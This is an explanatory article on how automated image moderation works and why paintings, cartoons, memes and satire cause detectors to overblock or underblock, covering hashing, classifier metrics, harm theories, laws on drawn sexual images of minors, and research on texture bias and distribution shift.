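# How artistic style, cartoons, memes and satire mislead automated harm detection

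## How automated image moderation works and how it errs

Automated image moderation uses software to find pictures that break a content rule, such as a ban on pornography, hate symbols or graphic violence. Social networks use it to check uploads, and the companies behind AI image generators use it to check their models' output. Its central component is an image safety classifier, a program that outputs either whether an image breaks a rule or the probability that it does. Many classifiers were trained mainly on photographs, but people also post paintings, comics, memes, satirical drawings and emoji. The software makes two opposite mistakes on these images, removing nudes and political cartoons that break no rule and allowing harmful material that is drawn, combined with a joke or hidden in a pattern.

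According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram. For most types of violation, Meta's technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it, and most removals are automatic.

### One image, from upload to appeal

When a user uploads a picture to a large social network, an early check compares it with images the company has already judged, without analyzing what it means. Software reduces the file to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of those images. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) describe two types of hash in *Do You See What I See?*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes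 little, and the operator decides how large a difference still counts as a match.

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released to other companies in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), turns a picture into 256 bits that record its coarse pattern of light and dark. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of those bits, or 128. A difference of 30 bits or fewer makes a confident match. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be 8, and 30 would lie more than 12 standard deviations below the average. The bits of real pictures are not fully independent, so McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr images. PDQ's distances still clustered tightly around half the bits, which keeps chance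 matches rare. A cruder method that records only colours gave each of three hashes to more than 20,000 different images.

Even a very good hash makes some mistakes at scale. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted messaging, estimates that a false match rate of 3 in 100 million would produce about 135 false matches a day across 4.5 billion harmless images. The larger limitation is that hash matching finds only images already in the bank, and a banned photograph redrawn by hand is a new image.

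A bank also applies the judgment behind each entry to every matching image. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes how the company fills its banks. Human reviewers choose the images, and two of them must agree on each entry in the bank for dangerous organizations. The software then deletes every match, covers it with a warning screen or leaves it alone, depending on the bank's settings. If a bank is set to delete, one wrong entry removes every copy of the image, as happened to the cartoon in that case.

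If the picture matches nothing, a classifier gives it a score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's decision then helps train the model. Reviewers cannot see everything, so Meta puts the potentially most harmful content first in the queue, and a borderline painting presumably ranks low.

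Users can appeal when a post is removed, and they still can under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a phased move to what the company calls "AI-first enforcement". People still write the policies, test the models and make the riskiest decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. In early tests, Meta's new systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta did not break that result down by image style.

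An image generator can apply similar checks to the user's written request before the model runs and to the finished picture before the user sees it. Checking the request alone is not enough, because a request for a martyrdom in the manner of a Baroque master may contain no forbidden word and still produce gore. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the output filter in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, as built around 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "porn". Hash matching helps little with generated images, because a newly made picture has no earlier copy in any bank.

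### How the detectors work

Early nudity detectors measured how much of a picture looked like skin. *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (Forsyth and Fleck, 1999) describes one that looked for smooth areas whose colour lay between the red of blood and the yellow-brown of melanin. If those areas covered at least 30% of the picture, a second stage searched them for limb-like cylinders and tried to join these into hips or a trunk with thighs. On 565 nudes and 4,289 other pictures, the skin test alone flagged 79% of the nudes and 11% of the rest. Adding the limb search reduced these figures to 43% and 4%. The full system also flagged 12 of 20 photographs of desserts, which have skin-like colours and many long parallel edges.

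In *Naked People Skin Filter*, Fleck and Forsyth give the exact range of hues and saturations that count as skin, and say that most of their test images showed white women. A rule like this would miss a nude in black ink on white paper, because the drawing contains no skin-coloured pixels.

Neural networks replaced these handwritten rules. A developer feeds the network many images that people have labelled as acceptable or not, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what skin looks like. A well-known example is Yahoo's *open nsfw* (Mahadeokar and colleagues, 2016), an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for nudity and sexual content. A picture that scores below 0.2 is probably safe and one above 0.8 is probably pornographic. The developers recommend human review for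 doubtful cases, and they state that the model does not address sketches or cartoons. The program will still return a score for a cartoon, and nothing in the score distinguishes it from a photograph's.

More recent detectors connect pictures with language. CLIP is a model that turns both images and phrases into long lists of numbers, so that a picture of a dog gets numbers close to those for "a photo of a dog". The closeness of two lists is used as a measure of how similar their meanings are. Q16, a CLIP-based classifier that many researchers use, compares each image with two learned reference points, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative, and assigns the image to the nearer one. Other classifiers keep CLIP's numbers and train only a small final layer on labelled images.

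A vision-language model takes an image and text together and answers in text, so an operator can write the policy into the prompt and ask whether the picture complies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents one such model, SafeGuard-VL, which passes or blocks a sexual image depending on whether the policy allows sexual content. This is useful for art, because a platform that permits painted nudes can add a sentence to the prompt instead of collecting thousands of new training images.

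However, the results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, only to classify images as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 score was 0.61 (F1, defined in the next part of this section, runs from 0 to 1). Adding definitions of the forbidden content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the models they examined missed small details, misread implied meanings and sometimes declined to judge a picture because of their safety training.

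Following a long rulebook is even harder. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests models on 2,166 image-text cases that draw on 93 rules from real platform policies. The models found part of the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into a decision the rules supported. Stating the rules explicitly did not reliably help.

Such models used to be too expensive for everyday moderation. In 2024, GPT-4V needed about $20 and 50 minutes to process 1,000 images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model for front-line use that returns a quick label and writes out its reasoning only on request.

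### Thresholds and the measures of error

An operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and acting on every image that scores above it. These decisions can err by removing or restricting an image that breaks no rule (overblocking, or a false positive) or by leaving up an image that breaks one (underblocking, or a false negative).

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other because the scores of harmful and harmless images overlap. Some paintings, for example, score higher than some pornographic photographs. Raising the threshold only removes flags, so it can reduce overblocking but can also increase underblocking. Lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a developer has to change how the filter scores images so that the scores overlap less.

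On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Hash matching involves the same trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations. Meta gives the example of a false health headline, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical image with two words changed to make the headline true. A loose match removes the corrected version along with the false one, while a strict match misses the screenshot.

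Reducing either false alarms or misses tends to increase the other, by an amount that varies with the detector. The strictest version of the nude finder that Forsyth and Fleck tested flagged only 0.6% of the ordinary pictures, but it found 7% of the nudes. They declined to name a best version because users differ in which mistake they mind more. Choosing between detectors involves the same trade-off. In the hate category, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

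Researchers summarize such results using recall, the share of harmful images that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. In the hate comparison, Q16 has a higher F1 score than GPT-4V (0.53 versus 0.42), but a platform mainly concerned about missing hateful images would prefer GPT-4V for its higher recall.

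AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful image higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. All these numbers are averages over the test images, so a good overall score can hide a blind spot, meaning a high error rate on one kind of image.

### A filter that is 99.7% accurate

An invented example shows how large a blind spot can be. A platform bans pornography but allows nude art, and it removes every image that its filter flags. It receives 1,000,000 images, including 10,000 pornographic photographs and 5,000 nude artworks. The filter flags 95% of the pornographic photographs, 35% of the artworks and 0.1% of everything else. The rates for pornography and art are close to those that Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured for one open classifier in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based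 content moderation of nudity*.

| Kind of image | Number | Flagged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic photographs | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Nude artworks | 5,000 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Everything else | 985,000 | 985 | 985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,235 | 3,235 |

The invented filter classifies 996,765 images correctly, an accuracy of about 99.7%, but it removes 1,750 artworks that the rules allow. Accuracy is a poor guide because almost every image is harmless. A program that flagged nothing would score 99.0%, and if the filter removed all 5,000 artworks, its accuracy would still be 99.4%. Shenkman and colleagues object to vendors' claims of "99.9% accuracy" for the same reason, since a program can reach that figure on rare material such as terrorist propaganda without detecting any of it.

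F1 is somewhat more informative. Recall is 95%, precision is 78% and F1 is 0.85, which shows that there are false alarms but not that artworks, half a percent of the images, account for 64% of the false alarms. AUROC is even less sensitive to errors on artworks, because they make up only about one in 200 of the harmless images. If a filter had an AUROC of 0.999 on the other harmless images but ranked every artwork above every pornographic photograph, its overall AUROC would still be about 0.994.

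F1 also depends on how common the harm is. If the filter's three rates stay the same but 9,000 of the 10,000 pornographic photographs are replaced with ordinary images, precision falls to 26% and F1 to 0.40. Forsyth and Fleck recognized this problem in 1999 and used the ratio of the percentage of nudes flagged to the percentage of other pictures flagged, which does not depend on the proportion of nudes.

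The platform could raise the threshold. Suppose the filter then flags 20% of the artworks and 80% of the pornographic photographs. That spares 750 artworks but leaves up another 1,500 pornographic photographs. The platform must decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, which it can do only if somebody has measured the error on artworks separately.

### Three causes of error

To fix a system that wrongly removes artworks, engineers need to know why the errors happened, not just how many there were. One possible cause is that the system misperceives the image, for example by mistaking a dessert for a body or missing a small symbol in the corner of a drawing. A person who saw only the picture would have judged it correctly, so the remedy is to improve the detector with better training images, closer analysis of details or a stronger model.

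In other cases the system recognizes what is in the picture but lacks context. Shenkman and colleagues mention photographs of baked goods, which can be innocent in one setting and advertise drugs in another. Violent footage may be propaganda when a militant group posts it and evidence when a human rights group does. The system needs information that better image recognition cannot supply, such as the caption, the account or the intended audience, and above all the stance of the post, meaning whether it endorses, reports, mocks or condemns what it shows. *RuleSafe-VL* therefore separately tests whether a model can identify when it has enough information to decide.

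Some errors come from the rule itself, which may be unclear or may not cover the kind of image being judged. Even people who see the image and know its context then disagree. The *UnsafeBench* annotators worked from written definitions but reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level). Researchers have had to set their own rules for art, and those rules conflict. Riccio and colleagues count every artistic nude as safe. Qu and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe content in artistic form should count as unsafe, but in their own tests they judge an image by its content and intention, regardless of style. A filter that flags an explicit painted nude can therefore be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

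## Which harms remain when a photograph becomes a drawing

Counting a detector's errors on drawings requires deciding first which drawings it should flag, and that depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Making an image can hurt someone. Showing it can hurt viewers or a recognizable person in it. An image can also stir up contempt for a group or encourage attacks on its members. Redrawing a photograph removes some of these harms, weakens others and occasionally makes one worse.

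Suppose police officers beat a man at a demonstration, and a news photographer takes a picture. A painter later makes an oil painting of the beating, a cartoonist draws it for a newspaper, and somebody posts it as a row of emoji showing a police officer, a fist and a bandaged face.

### Four kinds of harm

The harm done in making an image is clearest with photographs of child sexual abuse, because somebody had to abuse a child to take them. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a case about AI-generated images, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit recounts why the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of such photographs in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The photographs are a permanent record of the abuse, their circulation hurts the child again, and selling them gives people a motive to commit more abuse. A drawing made from imagination has no victim of this kind.

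In the police example, the officers would presumably have beaten the man with or without a photographer, so taking the picture did him no harm, although circulating it might. If they had beaten him for the camera, taking the picture would have contributed to the harm. No one had to be beaten to make the painting, the cartoon or the emoji, provided that the artists made them from scratch. A "painting" made by putting the news photograph through a style filter is still a record of a real man's injuries.

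Harm to the person depicted remains as long as people can recognize them. The painter may reproduce the man's face exactly, and a caricaturist can make an officer recognizable with a nose and a badge number. The emoji identify nobody unless a caption names someone. Stylization does reduce the risk of false belief. If the beating never happened, a fake photograph of it would persuade people that real officers had committed a crime, while a cartoon would mostly express the cartoonist's opinion of the police. But a drawing can still humiliate someone even if nobody takes it for evidence.

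A picture of violence can also distress viewers, depending largely on how much detail it shows. A bandaged yellow face upsets hardly anyone, but an oil painting can show a wound in more detail than a blurred phone picture, so the medium alone is a poor guide to how distressing a picture is. A cartoon style can even bring disturbing material to viewers less able to cope with it, as with videos aimed at children.

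Contempt and incitement carry over best to a drawing because they depend on the message. The photograph mainly records that the beating took place, but a cartoonist can draw the beaten man as a rat and the officers as pest controllers, which insults everyone who shares his ethnicity. Qu and colleagues took their definition of hate from OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E image generator. It includes hateful symbols, negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups to animals or objects, and most of these are easier to draw than to photograph. Even the emoji can incite violence if the words after them give a time and place for the next beating.

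A single label such as "violence" combines these harms. A filter enforcing a rule against gory images should flag the photograph if it is bloody enough, and perhaps the painting, but not the cartoon or the emoji. A filter enforcing a rule against incitement should flag any version that calls for more beatings and leave up any version that condemns the police.

### The argument that a drawing harms no one

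The case for exempting drawings from harm rules has four premises:

1. Making the drawing hurt nobody.
2. It shows no real, recognizable person.
3. Viewers know that it is a drawing, and anyone who dislikes it can look away.
4. If somebody later commits a crime, the criminal is responsible and the drawing is not.

If all four are true, a platform has no harm to prevent and should leave the drawing up.

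The premise that no real child was involved in making a picture fails when the artist or the software started from a real image. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court protected some sexual images made without children. It did not rule on morphed pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child, but noted that they affect that child's interests. Image generators can also connect a picture to real victims, though less directly. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train models on abuse photographs or on the likeness of a particular child, and one web page linked to models that reproduced 128 named victims. A picture from such a model could look like a cartoon and still depend on real abuse, and a moderator who sees only the picture cannot tell whether it does.

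No recognizable person appears in the emoji, but many political cartoons depict one. Being recognizable does not by itself justify removing a cartoon, since a police chief has to put up with caricature in a way that a private person does not. The case for removal is much stronger for private people, and above all for children. Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reported that Japanese police handled 123 such cases in six months, up from 60 a year earlier, and that 79 of the victims were junior high school students. If somebody restyled one of those pictures as anime and other students still recognized the victim, much of the humiliation would remain.

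Looking away protects only people who can choose what they see. Feeds show people, including children, pictures they did not ask for. Offenders also show sexual images to children to groom them, and in 1996 the US Congress found that this risk is the same whether the images show real or computer-generated children. The Supreme Court replied in 2002 that a government cannot ban material fit for adults because it may reach a child. That is a good argument against a criminal ban, but a weaker one against an age limit or a warning screen, which keeps the picture available to adults who want to see it.

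The premise about responsibility has the most support in court. The US government argued that virtual abuse images encourage people to commit abuse, but the Supreme Court said the government had shown only a remote connection between the two. The government also argued that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images sold equally well.

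The Seventh Circuit looked at the research on encouragement again in 2026 and called it inconclusive. One US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in other aggravating conduct before or alongside that offence. This figure covers only people who were caught, and it doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. An earlier report by the same commission found that most research did not support a causal effect in people without other risk factors, but neither finding is specific to drawings.

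A drawing that tells people to attack someone is still harmful, because its author has taken part in the attack by calling for it. A drawing that expresses contempt for a group can also do harm even if no crime follows, since members of the group can suffer from seeing it.

The argument therefore holds for an invented battle between invented people, which can satisfy every premise, but it doesn't justify a general exemption. The court rulings also concern what a government may punish. A platform can reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm, because putting a warning screen over a painting is far less severe than imprisoning someone.

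### The argument for judging content regardless of form

*UnsafeBench* (Qu et al.) adopts the opposite rule, ignoring style and considering only content and intention. If a detector labels an artistic fight scene safe, that can count as a failure to detect violence.

The rule assumes that a change of style leaves the content alone. This is roughly true of the photograph and a faithful painting of it, but less true of the emoji. They show that the police hit somebody, but not who, how hard or with what injuries, so an annotator who labels them "violence" is labelling their subject. Restyling can also change a picture's content unintentionally. To test detectors, Qu and colleagues had an image generator redraw 40 unsafe photographs "in the style of oil painting" at several strengths, and rearranged each photograph as a grid. After manually checking for altered content, they kept only 17 of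 the 40 photographs, along with their variations.

A second assumption, that harm follows from content, is mostly true of contempt. But the harm done in making an image depends on where the image came from, and whether it misleads people depends on how much it looks like a photograph. Two pictures of the same subject can therefore deserve different moderation decisions.

The artist's intention is supposed to fill some of this gap, but the picture often doesn't show it. A cartoonist who hates police brutality and one who enjoys it could draw the same officers with the same batons.

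The best reason for the rule is that if a platform exempts paintings, anyone can put a forbidden photograph through a style filter and post the result with almost no effort. A narrower rule would treat a restyled photograph as a photograph and judge original drawings separately. British law does something close to this. According to the explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, the legal definition of an indecent photograph of a child includes a tracing of one. The narrower rule is hard to enforce automatically because a filter usually receives only the finished picture, whereas a police officer may find the original photograph on a suspect's computer.

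Treating drawings and photographs alike is therefore a sound starting point for detecting hate, incitement and sexual images of recognizable people, but a poor one for gore and deception. Much of the harm from gore comes from how much detail is visible, and much of the harm from deception comes from the image looking like a photograph.

### What platforms, benchmarks and generators do

Meta exempts drawings from its policy on graphic violence but still applies other rules to them. The cartoon in the Colombian police case closely resembles the third version of the beating, with three uniformed officers, raised batons and blood beneath a man's head. Meta told the Oversight Board that its Violent and Graphic Content policy could have been relevant but "does not apply to images such as cartoons". Meta described no such exemption in its rules on dangerous organizations and incitement, both of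 which reviewers had wrongly applied to the drawing.

This division makes sense if the graphic-violence policy exists to spare viewers the sight of real injuries. However, the decision quotes that policy as banning content that "glorifies violence or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others". Cartoons can do that too, so sparing viewers the sight of real injuries doesn't justify exempting all cartoons, unless another policy covers drawings that celebrate violence.

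Some research benchmarks instead label pictures as risky even when they are clearly fictional or stylised. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,432 requests that lead image generators to produce "risky" pictures. One asks for a legendary samurai who beheads an enemy, and the recorded reasons are a clearly identifiable sword and explicit combat. Another asks for a nightmarish monster, and the recorded reason is a distorted and grotesque creature. A surreal portrait of Donald Trump counts as politically sensitive because it contains a cartoon version of him, and a picture of Elsa from the film *Frozen* counts as a copyright risk.

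These labels follow from how the benchmark defines risk. Zhang and colleagues drew their categories from the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies. The categories include material that offends users, exposes companies to legal liability or provokes public controversy. A company may have good reasons to avoid a lawsuit over a picture of Elsa, but those reasons have little to do with whether the picture hurts anyone who sees it or appears in it.

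The definition also affects how to interpret the results. Zhang and colleagues report that more capable generators tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 produced at least one risky picture for 95.0% of the requests about weapons and conflict, compared with 84.6% for the much older version 1.4. Some of that increase may be simply because the newer model is better at drawing what was requested, such as a sword.

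*T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, makes similar choices. It lists "disturbing" and "humiliation" as categories of toxic content, alongside hate and sexual material, and classes an example request for a "cinematic view of a cat fighting a dog" as violence. A filter that allowed the resulting picture would be wrong by that standard, but probably right for a website that hosts fantasy art or children's comics. Anyone comparing filters on such a benchmark needs to read its labels before trusting the scores.

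OpenAI's documents for its image generators put more weight on photographic appearance. OpenAI (2025) listed photorealism among the new risks when it added image generation to GPT-4o. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeats the warning. The system card for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, says that the company restricted uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person at launch, wording that does not cover a caricature, even an easily recognized one.

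Neither ChatGPT Images card exempts drawings in general. The safety tests for version 2.5 include requests for religious satire, which is often drawn, among the things the system should protect against. In those tests, the system let through a forbidden picture for about 1% of the hostile requests. OpenAI gives separate figures for sexual content, hate, violence and other policy areas but not for different styles, so the figures would not reveal a weakness specific to cartoons. The company says it now evaluates the likely harm of an output instead of simply matching it to a list of categories. That change could help with fantasy combat, where the category "violence" is a poor guide to harm.

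### Drawn sexual images of minors in three legal systems

Legislators have had to decide more precisely for sexual images of children than for any other subject whether the law covers drawings. American, British and Japanese law all ban sexual photographs of real children but differ on sexual images of children who do not exist.

| | Realistic image of an invented child | Drawing of an invented child |
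|---|---|---|
| United States | Illegal if obscene, but one appeals court protects possession at home | Same obscenity test |
| United Kingdom | Illegal if indecent, because it looks like a photograph | Illegal to possess if it is pornographic and meets a test close to obscenity |
| Japan | Outside the 2014 ban on possession | Outside the 2014 ban on possession |

American law lets states ban sexual photographs of real children, obscene or not, and punish people who keep them at home, because making the images harms the children. Without a real child, that reason doesn't apply, so a ban has to rely on obscenity. An image is obscene if the average person, by community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2003 Congress banned obscene images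 "of any kind" that depict minors, whether or not the minor exists.

Two recent decisions apply that statute. In October 2025 the Eighth Circuit, in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. It held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing, at home, photorealistic images he is accused of making with Stable Diffusion. The government conceded that the images showed no actual child, and a 1969 precedent protects the private possession of obscene material. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor were not part of the appeal and remain. The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because they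 concern different acts, receiving and possessing.

Whether an image looked like a photograph made no difference to the constitutional test, but it may in future. Two of the three Seventh Circuit judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance now that AI-generated images are almost indistinguishable from photographs. They recalled Justice Clarence Thomas's warning in 2002 that such technology might one day stop prosecutors from proving that the child in an image is real, which he thought could justify regulating some otherwise lawful images. That argument hardly applies to cartoons, because nobody would mistake them for evidence of a real crime.

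British law already distinguishes between images by appearance. An image that looks like a photograph falls under the same legislation as an indecent photograph, even if a computer made it. Drawings, cartoons and manga fall under a separate possession offence in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. That offence includes imaginary children but has a higher threshold. The image must be pornographic, must contain specified sexual content, and must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". If the image is part of a longer narrative, the court considers that context. The offence has no exception for possession at home, whereas the Seventh Circuit's ruling does.

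In 2026 Parliament extended this approach to the tools that make images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program adapted to create child sexual abuse images, and its definition includes the drawings covered by the 2009 Act. The section did not take effect when the Act became law. In its factsheet, the government justifies the measure mainly by citing photorealistic images, which can show real children and make victims harder to identify. It also says that offenders use AI images for grooming and blackmail, and that the images normalize abuse. The reasons about grooming and normalization could apply to drawings too, but the factsheet contains no separate evidence about drawings.

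Japan's law has focused most closely on protecting real children. Its 2014 ban on possessing child pornography covered photographs and videos of real children but excluded manga, anime and computer graphics after calls to protect free expression (Taipei Times, 2014). Generative AI has blurred that distinction because it can make a new sexual image from an ordinary photograph of a real child. The Japan Times (2025) described such images as a legal grey zone.

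The government's response has mostly concerned pictures of real people. In May 2025 the minister Minoru Kiuchi told a parliamentary committee that the government would first use existing criminal laws, according to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, a guide to Japan's parliamentary debates. Where those laws fell short, officials could investigate and issue guidance under a new AI law. In November 2026 *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported a plan to strengthen that law. A Nagoya court has also treated AI-generated explicit images as child pornography. The Japan Times' *Nagoya court recognizes AI-created explicit images as child pornography* called it the first Japanese case to apply the child pornography law to possession of sexual deepfakes. The ruling does not by itself extend the ban to manga about fictional children.

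These differences affect anyone who carries an image across a border and any platform that operates in several countries. In October 2025 French authorities arrested a Japanese football official who had viewed AI-generated images on a flight to Paris. The South China Morning Post reported that he told a court he had not known this was a crime in France, where the law covers any pornographic depiction of a minor, real or fictional.

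## Why detectors trained on photographs misread paintings and cartoons

Software that enforces a law or platform policy on drawings first has to recognize what a drawing shows. Many image safety classifiers learned to recognize harmful content from photographs. A painting of a stabbing shares few surface details with a photograph of one, so a classifier that handles the photograph well may fail on the painting.

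A distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and the images it is used on. It causes errors because training favours any pattern that separates the labelled images, even one unrelated to the rule the system is meant to enforce. Suppose nearly every pornographic picture in a training set shows the fine grain and shine of photographed skin. A classifier can then score well by responding to grain and shine. It may miss an explicit anime picture, whose flat colours have neither, and flag a harmless oil portrait whose varnish has a similar shine. Developers who test it only on photographs will see neither error.

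### Training without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the training images matter for CLIP, the model that many safety classifiers use to turn pictures into numbers. Older networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs, and struggled with sketches and paintings. CLIP did well on them, so it had seemed largely immune to the shift from photographs to art.

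One possible reason was that CLIP's training data, scraped from the web, contained many drawings. To check, the researchers labelled images by hand and trained a program to separate natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and graphics. Using this program, they estimated that renditions make up 13.9% of LAION, a large public collection of web images, but only 1.2% of ImageNet.

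They then trained new copies of CLIP from scratch. A copy trained on 57 million natural images and no renditions named the object correctly in 39.7% of natural test images and 17.8% of renditions. For another copy, they replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions. Its accuracy was 40.8% on renditions and barely changed on natural images, at 39.0%.

Both copies had the same design and number of training images, so the gap comes from the kind of image. Adding more photographs would probably not close it. On most rendition tests, copies trained without renditions were only about 40% as accurate as copies trained on ordinary web data, at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. Photographs did help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy.

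These tests measure whether a model can name an object, not whether it can judge if a picture is harmful. In a safety classifier built on CLIP, the shift can also arise in a second stage of training. Web-trained CLIP has seen millions of drawings, but the developer then trains a small final layer on images labelled safe or unsafe. If those images are all photographs, the final layer is trained without any examples of how to classify a painted nude.

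### Texture and shape

An older experiment suggested that networks trained on photographs might rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. For instance, they used a style-transfer program to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes two others, a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane's outline filled with clock faces.

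The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories of object. They used only source images that all four networks in the test had classified correctly, so a network could recognize both the cat and the elephant skin separately. People saw each picture for three-tenths of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

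"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" (2019) tested people and four neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

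In a second experiment, closer to the problem of moderating art, Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of the restyled ones. The same network trained on the restyled images reached 79.0% on restyled images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, and its shape bias rose to 81%.

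The network's learning transferred much better from paintings to photographs than from photographs to paintings, probably because a network can recognize objects in photographs from small patches alone. A version limited to patches nine pixels wide reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on restyled images, where surface texture no longer indicates the object.

### Objections to the texture test

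Later researchers have found serious flaws in the test with conflicting cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the style-transfer program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The people tested answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on restyled images did.

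The shape-bias score can also mislead because it is a ratio. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, which gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to read. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained networks choose from all their usual labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

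Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. These results suggest that the older networks depended mainly on small local shapes, and that better training considerably reduced this dependence.

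This correction changes the explanation for why detectors misread cartoons, but has less effect on the prediction that they will. Smoothing a photograph leaves its edges in place, whereas a cartoonist redraws them, so a cartoon eye has neither the texture nor the local shape of a photographed one. A network that depends on either could fail. If local shape matters most, an oil painting that closely follows a photograph's contours should cause less trouble. The fall from 92.9% to 16.4% on restyled images does not depend on the disputed score, although the style-transfer program sometimes distorts shapes as well as changing texture.

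### Vision-language models

Vision-language models show a weaker version of the texture bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models, including GPT-4V, on the elephant-skinned cat and similar images. When the models picked from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the human 96%. Rewording the prompt could shift the score only within a range of 49% to 72%.

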